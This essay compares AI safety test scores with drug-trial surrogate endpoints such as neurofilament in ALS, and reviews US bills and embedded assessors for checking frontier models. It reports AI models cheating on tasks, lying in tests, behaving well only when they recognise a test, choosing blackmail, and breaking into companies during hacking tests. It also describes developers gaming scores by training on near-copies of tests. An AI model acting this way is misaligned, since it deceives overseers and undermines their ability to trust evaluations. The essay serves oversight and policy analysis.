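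Fable 5.2 has a low rate on the tracker, 4.1%, but peralice's observations suggest that it may cheat more in ordinary work than its test scores imply. Hsu and Arnesen, however, found that models did worse in tests than in real use. It is therefore hard to tell whether the tracker's percentages are likely to be too high or too low.

A direct check would be to measure how often each of the same 20 models cheats in similar real work and see whether the two rankings agree. Developers and large customers have the necessary records, but they would also need a better way to spot cheating than the models in HackBench.

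The ranking may change what it measures. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes it will start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. That competition would give them a reason to train for low cheating rates. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them directly, but they could write similar scenarios, as Anthropic did with its near-copies of the blackmail test.

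## Where the comparison between neurofilament and AI safety metrics holds and fails

If AI companies start competing on a public cheating score, they will have a reason to improve the score itself, just as drug companies now have a reason to lower NfL. Both measures are proxies, but a safety test is easier to fool than a blood marker in some ways and much easier to check in others.

### The same questions for each case

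| Case and proxy | Why the proxy might predict the outcome | What moved the proxy | Was the outcome measured? | Who gains from a good score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tofersen: NfL | A toxic protein damages nerve fibres, which leak NfL | The drug reduced the protein | Yes, but too imprecisely to show a benefit | Biogen, and patients if the drug works |
| CNM-Au8: NfL | Damaged fibres leak NfL | Unclear, and by only 10% | Yes, with no clear effect | Clene, and patients if the drug works |
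| Arrhythmia drugs: extra heartbeats | Patients with many extra beats die suddenly more often | The drugs suppressed the beats | Yes, and deaths rose | Manufacturers |
| Anti-scheming training: covert actions in tests | Lying in a test resembles lying in use | Training, perhaps partly through test recognition | Only in chats that resemble real use | OpenAI |
| Blackmail test: unethical choices | The same values should guide the model elsewhere | Training on near-copies of the test | No, only a broader audit | Anthropic |
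| Biology benchmarks: correct answers | Knowledge might help novices in a laboratory | General progress in AI | Partly, with supervised laboratory tasks | Mixed, since a high score advertises skill but signals danger |
| Claude Mythos 5: alignment tests | Mild faults in tests may mean worse ones in use | A change in training made it slightly worse | Break-ins came to light, but no rates | Anthropic |
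| Gray Swan's ranking: cheating | Cheating on sample tasks may predict cheating at work | Unknown | Not yet | Developers near the top |

For every drug in the table, researchers measured the outcome in randomised patients. The results were unclear for two of the drugs and showed that the arrhythmia drugs did serious harm. Among the AI cases, only the biology benchmarks have been followed by a randomised trial, and that trial measured success in a supervised laboratory, which is itself a proxy for harm.

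AI scores also lack the weaker kind of evidence that NfL has. Cohort studies showed that ALS patients with high NfL decline faster and die sooner, but nobody has shown that AI models with worse safety scores cause more trouble in use. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of six models comes closest, and it found that the models behaved worse in tests than in real work. On the scale that health agencies use to rank surrogates, NfL in ALS has reached the middle level, while most AI safety scores are still at the bottom, where the only support is that the link sounds plausible.

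In most of these cases, whoever gains from a good score also produces it. That was true of Biogen too, which proposed NfL as the basis for approval after seeing the trial results. But FDA staff had the data on individual patients, reran the company's analyses and published where they disagreed. Readers of an AI system card usually have only the developer's account.

Companies can also try to influence how much a score will count. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft law that Anthropic circulated to members of Congress. Hashim argues that the draft is much weaker than the main House bill and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

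### What carries over from drug trials

The difference between correlation and validation applies to AI with little change. In a hypothetical group of ten developers, five are careful and five are careless. Each careful developer's model cheats in 2% of test runs and causes one incident a year, while each careless developer's model cheats in 20% of runs and causes ten. Across the group, the cheating rate predicts incidents perfectly. One careless developer then trains its model on the test until the cheating rate falls to 2%, but changes nothing else, and the model still causes ten incidents a year. As with drug B, the score improved, but not through whatever had been preventing incidents at the careful companies.

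Buyse and colleagues' remedy was to compare effects across many trials. AI developers could do the same by treating each training method as a trial and recording how much it changed the test score and how much it changed behaviour in use. The anti-scheming training gives one rough pair of results, since unwanted behaviour fell by 97% in the tests and by 55% in realistic chats. Training on near-copies of the blackmail test gives another, since unwanted behaviour fell by about a third on the test but the audit showed no improvement.

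Fifty such pairs would be enough to estimate a surrogate threshold, the smallest improvement on the test that reliably predicts some improvement in use. ALS researchers may wait decades for fifty informative trials. Anthropic's automated researchers needed about half an hour to train a model with each new method, so a developer might collect fifty pairs in weeks. Measuring behaviour in real use would take longer than the training, and a second invented test can't replace it. The threshold would also hold only for training methods similar to those used to estimate it.

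Regulators and developers can also copy the FDA's practice of accepting a proxy for one stated use. The FDA says a surrogate's acceptability depends partly on the disease, the patients and how the drug works. For an AI test, the equivalents are the kind of harm, the setting and the training method. A developer might show that a low cheating score predicts honest work by a coding assistant that has no internet access and hasn't been trained on similar tests. That result would be little evidence of how honestly the same model works in a team of agents, or how honestly its successor works after training on near-copies of the test.

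Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows what can happen without such limits. The company could have described its alignment results as evidence only about the situations it had tested, and treated the model's behaviour in impossible hacking tasks as unknown.

The third part of the FDA's approach is to require a later check on whether early acceptance was right. The agency advises companies to consider, before seeking accelerated approval, whether a confirmatory trial would be feasible. Biogen had already submitted the final plan for ATLAS when the agency approved tofersen. An AI developer that wants to release a model based on a test score could likewise state beforehand what it expects to see in use and how anyone could tell if that expectation was wrong.

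### Samples of behaviour

A model may recognise a test and behave well only then, a problem NfL doesn't have because a drug can't detect the assay. Medicine has a similar problem when it measures function, because patients who guess that they are taking the real drug may report feeling better. Blinding deals with this as long as both groups are equally likely to make that guess, but the comparison becomes biased if the drug itself reveals who is taking it. Anti-scheming training had that effect, because the trained models wrote more often than the untrained ones that they were being tested. For this problem, the ALSFRS-R, which measures function, is a better comparison than NfL.

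The ALSFRS-R is also the better comparison because a safety test for lying directly measures behavior that developers want to reduce, although in an artificial setting, whereas NfL is only a by-product of damage. Such a test resembles an intermediate clinical endpoint, an early measure of patients' condition. The main uncertainty is then whether the sample is representative, which is easier to find out than whether a by-product in the blood reflects a disease.

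This advantage depends on which outcome we are worried about, though. A test of lying samples the outcome directly if the worry is that a model will lie to its users. But if we are worried that a future model will secretly work against its developers for months, small lies by today's models are a fairly distant surrogate. A biology benchmark is also a surrogate, because answering a question about a virus doesn't itself harm anyone.

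### Harms that may leave no data

Researchers can gather evidence about ALS quickly because most patients die within a few years, and nearly everyone in the placebo group of ATLAS should develop the disease within a year.

A catastrophe caused by AI might never happen, or might happen once. Suppose 20 leading models are each used for a year without a catastrophe. If they all carry the same risk, the data are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a risk as high as 14% per model per year. Showing that the risk is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. No confirmatory study can do that, and nobody would want to run one in which failure meant a catastrophe.

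For the worst harms, researchers have to confirm safety metrics against lesser events, such as break-ins, attempts to leave a sandbox and lies to developers. This is better than relying on tests alone because these events happen in the real world. But a model that causes few small incidents could still cause a large one, so even the best available outcome measure for catastrophic risk is a proxy.

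Common misbehaviour is much easier to study. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. If those were also their rates in ordinary work, then by a standard calculation, about 340 sessions with each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. VALOR would have needed roughly 2,000 patients to detect its much less clear effect. Large AI companies can collect that many sessions in moments, though they would still need a reliable way to detect cheating.

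### Models that change faster than the evidence

A drug molecule stays the same, so the result of ATLAS in 2027 will apply to the tofersen that the FDA approved in 2023. AI models, however, are replaced within months. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by December Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2. A four-year study of either model would end long after most customers had switched to a newer one.

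Confirmation can still be worthwhile if it validates the test rather than the model. If a cheating score predicts how several successive models behave in use, developers have some reason to trust it for the next one. But a new generation may be better at recognising tests, or its developers may have trained it in a way that breaks the relationship between score and behaviour. Buyse and colleagues had a similar concern about applying results from old chemotherapy to new antibodies.

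Relyvrio's maker withdrew the drug from the market after its confirmatory trial failed. If a developer has already replaced an AI model by the time similar evidence arrives, there may be nothing left to withdraw, and the evidence helps only if it changes how the next model is tested.

### Who takes the risk

A person with SOD1-ALS who takes tofersen accepts a risk of spinal inflammation in return for a chance of slower decline. The patient bears the risk and receives any benefit, a doctor explains both, and the patient can stop treatment. The FDA also considered the lack of alternatives when it accepted weaker evidence.

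The companies that Claude models broke into during hacking tests weren't customers and hadn't agreed to anything. The people who might suffer from a weapon that a model helped build would have no say either. The argument from unmet need is also usually weaker for AI, because a customer who can't have the newest model can keep using the previous one.

A legislature can accept risks on the public's behalf, as it does for dams and air travel, which is a reason to decide openly rather than leave the choice to one company. Liability is another partial substitute for consent. It gives people harmed by a model a claim against its developer, and it gives the developer a reason to be careful. One of the bills in Congress would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

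### Repeating, varying and hiding the test

Nobody can return VALOR's 108 patients to the start of the trial and give the placebo group tofersen. AI researchers can do something very similar with a model. They can restart it from the moment before it misbehaved, run it a hundred times, then remove a remark about being tested and run it again. This is how Anthropic learned that its research model's decision to stop attacking a real target had probably been luck.

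Running one scenario 10,000 times gives a precise figure only for that scenario, much as measuring one patient's NfL 10,000 times would give a precise figure only for that patient. To learn how a model behaves in general, researchers need many different scenarios, which are harder to produce than repeat runs. The anti-scheming study had more than 180 scenarios, but they belonged to only 26 tests.

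Researchers can also keep AI tests secret, so that developers can't train models on the questions. There is little point in hiding an NfL assay from a drug. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal for a US Department of Energy testing programme that would include blind evaluations and independent assessments where feasible. A model that recognises tests by their general style could still identify a secret one. A test also becomes less secret with use, because a developer that learns its model's score can adjust the training and try again.

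### Will selecting drugs by NfL bring the two cases closer?

So far, tofersen's effect on NfL looks like a consequence of Biogen targeting the SOD1 protein, not of a search for anything that lowers NfL. Companies may start choosing drugs for their effect on NfL now that the marker has led to one approval and Clene is citing the precedent. They can use it to decide which drugs to continue after a mid-stage trial, a use that Benatar, Wuu and Turner accept. If many companies do this, the drugs that reach regulators will be the ones that lowered NfL the most, whether or not the drop reflects a benefit to patients.

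The pressure will still be much weaker than in AI. A company might choose the best of five drugs after small human trials. On average, the best of five scores about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 scores about 3.2 above it. If half of the variation is chance, half of each lead is luck. AI training goes further than selection because it repeatedly adjusts a model in whatever direction improves the score.

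Drug development could move some way towards this. If companies screened thousands of compounds for their effect on neurofilament release in laboratory-grown nerve cells, they would find some that interfere with the release or the measurement without protecting the cells. A regulator could then ask, as the FDA did with tofersen, for evidence that the drug acted on its intended target before NfL fell.

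Wider use of NfL would make it more like an AI score in one respect, because people would be choosing drugs for their effect on it. But it wouldn't create anything like evaluation awareness. A drug chosen for a misleading effect on NfL would keep having that same effect, and a trial that measures patients' function can show that the effect is misleading.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the analogy with drug regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out a minimum set of experiments and the government's licence depends at least partly on them. They thought such regulation fits advanced AI badly in several ways. The product is hard to define when developers keep changing it and other firms build on it. Regulators don't know all the possible harms, let alone how likely they are.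 Harm from a model can also spread well beyond the person using it. They thought better tests and experience with lighter rules might overcome some of these problems.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their paper, is more favourable and argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. But it also recommends steps for governments to take before they apply such a regime.

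The FDA's system works as well as it does because researchers usually know how to measure whether patients got better. Both works point to the same weakness in a licence for AI, which could copy the FDA's forms and deadlines without having anything comparable to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one blueprint for federal oversight, warns of a further problem, that a requirement to test before release binds only to the extent that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up.

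### The bills in Congress

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

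The MONITOR Act is closest to drug approval, because developers would need permission to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before anyone uses them, even internally. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both it and the MONITOR Act would leave testing to independent organisations.

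The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want companies to report incidents as well. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and by then the models that prompted it will be out of date.

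People disagree about who should do the testing. Private testers hired by developers have a reason to please them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government start the testing, because no private market for it exists yet, and hand it over gradually if one develops. The group also asks for a way to confirm that safety standards are effective as well as that companies follow them, which most proposals leave vague.

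### Looking for the confirmatory step

A confirmatory trial tests a predicted benefit by a deadline, using a measure other than the original proxy. If the prediction fails, the approval is at risk.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes nearest, although Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill and details may have changed. It would license outside organisations that verify developers' safety measures. The government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models the organisation had verified turned out not to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, or if new technology had made its methods obsolete. Fathom, which supports the bill, describes this as a power to act when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

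This is a real consequence for trusting a bad test, but it falls on the tester, not the model, and only if somebody notices the failure. The bill defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely each is. A model could fail that standard for years without causing a catastrophe, and one that met it could still cause one through bad luck. The FDA requires a company to look for the benefit, whereas this clause applies only after a failure comes to light.

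An exception covers verifiers that reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. That is fair, but it might encourage verifiers to protect themselves by reporting every conceivable weakness, which would make important warnings harder to find.

The bill's incident-reporting rules could supply some of the missing data. Developers would have to report four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), loss of control, actual catastrophic harm, and deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only one of the four requires anyone to have been hurt. Deception wouldn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. The regulator couldn't turn the reports into rates without knowing how much each model was used.

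The bill's emergency powers differ from the withdrawal of a drug because the government, not the developer, would have to make the case. The official *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and for up to 90 days, renewable, on a full finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A drug company has to prove its case before approval and again afterwards, but a model whose safety score had proved badly wrong could stay in use unless the government could show imminent danger.

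### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors already work at two AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, each with a set scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

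These people are better placed than anyone else outside the companies to compare test scores with real behaviour, if their access covers records of actual use. But having access doesn't oblige them to make the comparison, and the company has a say in the scope. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups object that companies decide how far such commitments go. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants the law to require independent monitors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

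A confirmatory step could build on these arrangements. Suppose a developer predicts before release that its model will cheat in no more than 2% of ordinary coding sessions. Within 60 days, an assessor draws 1,000 sessions at random and finds cheating in 60, or 6%. The prediction has failed, so the developer restricts the model and can't use the same test to support its next release until someone explains the gap. Sessions would need to be anonymous, and the assessor would need a reliable way to identify cheating. Neither the official summary of the July FRONTIER Act nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills mentions a duty of this kind.

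Such a check would work for frequent, visible misbehaviour, but would do little to detect rare catastrophes or a model that behaved well for 60 days and badly later.

### The cost of refusing imperfect proxies

If the FDA had waited for the ATLAS results, Americans with SOD1-ALS would not have had general access to tofersen until at least late 2027, more than four years after it was actually approved. Median survival with the A5V mutation is 1.2 years. Tofersen probably slows the disease, so some patients would probably have lost months or years of life because of the delay. The rules for accelerated approval explicitly allow for uncertainty about a surrogate, since usually nobody knows how much clinical benefit a given change in it represents.

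How much uncertainty is tolerable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose approving a drug that works does 10 units of good, and approving one that doesn't work does 2 units of harm through side effects and false hope. Approval is then worthwhile if the chance that the drug works is above 2/(10 + 2), or about 17%. If releasing an AI model does 10 units of good when it is safe and 1,000 units of harm when it isn't, the same formula requires about a 99% chance that it is safe. The numbers are invented, but they show why a proxy that is good enough for tofersen may be far too weak for a model that could cause a catastrophe. The July FRONTIER text also weighs benefits against risks, though the people who benefit from a model may not be the ones it endangers.

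Rejecting imperfect safety scores may also leave developers with even less evidence, since they can't use a count of catastrophes instead. High scores on biology benchmarks prompted the laboratory trial with novices. Before the break-ins, Anthropic's tests had found milder forms of recklessness, although the company underestimated them.

Delaying a release can also keep a worse model in use. In OpenAI's simulation based on real coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If that difference is real, holding Astra back until someone had validated the simulation would have left customers with the model that misbehaved more. The argument is weaker when the new model is also far more capable, because each incident can do much more harm even if incidents are rarer.

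A developer can more easily use a safety test score to stop a release than to justify one. If a model plants malicious software in a test, the developer has good reason to hold it back, even if the test is artificial and the model might have behaved better elsewhere. If that decision is wrong, the release is delayed by a few months. If the model passes, the developer still has to show that the test covers the situations in which people will use it.
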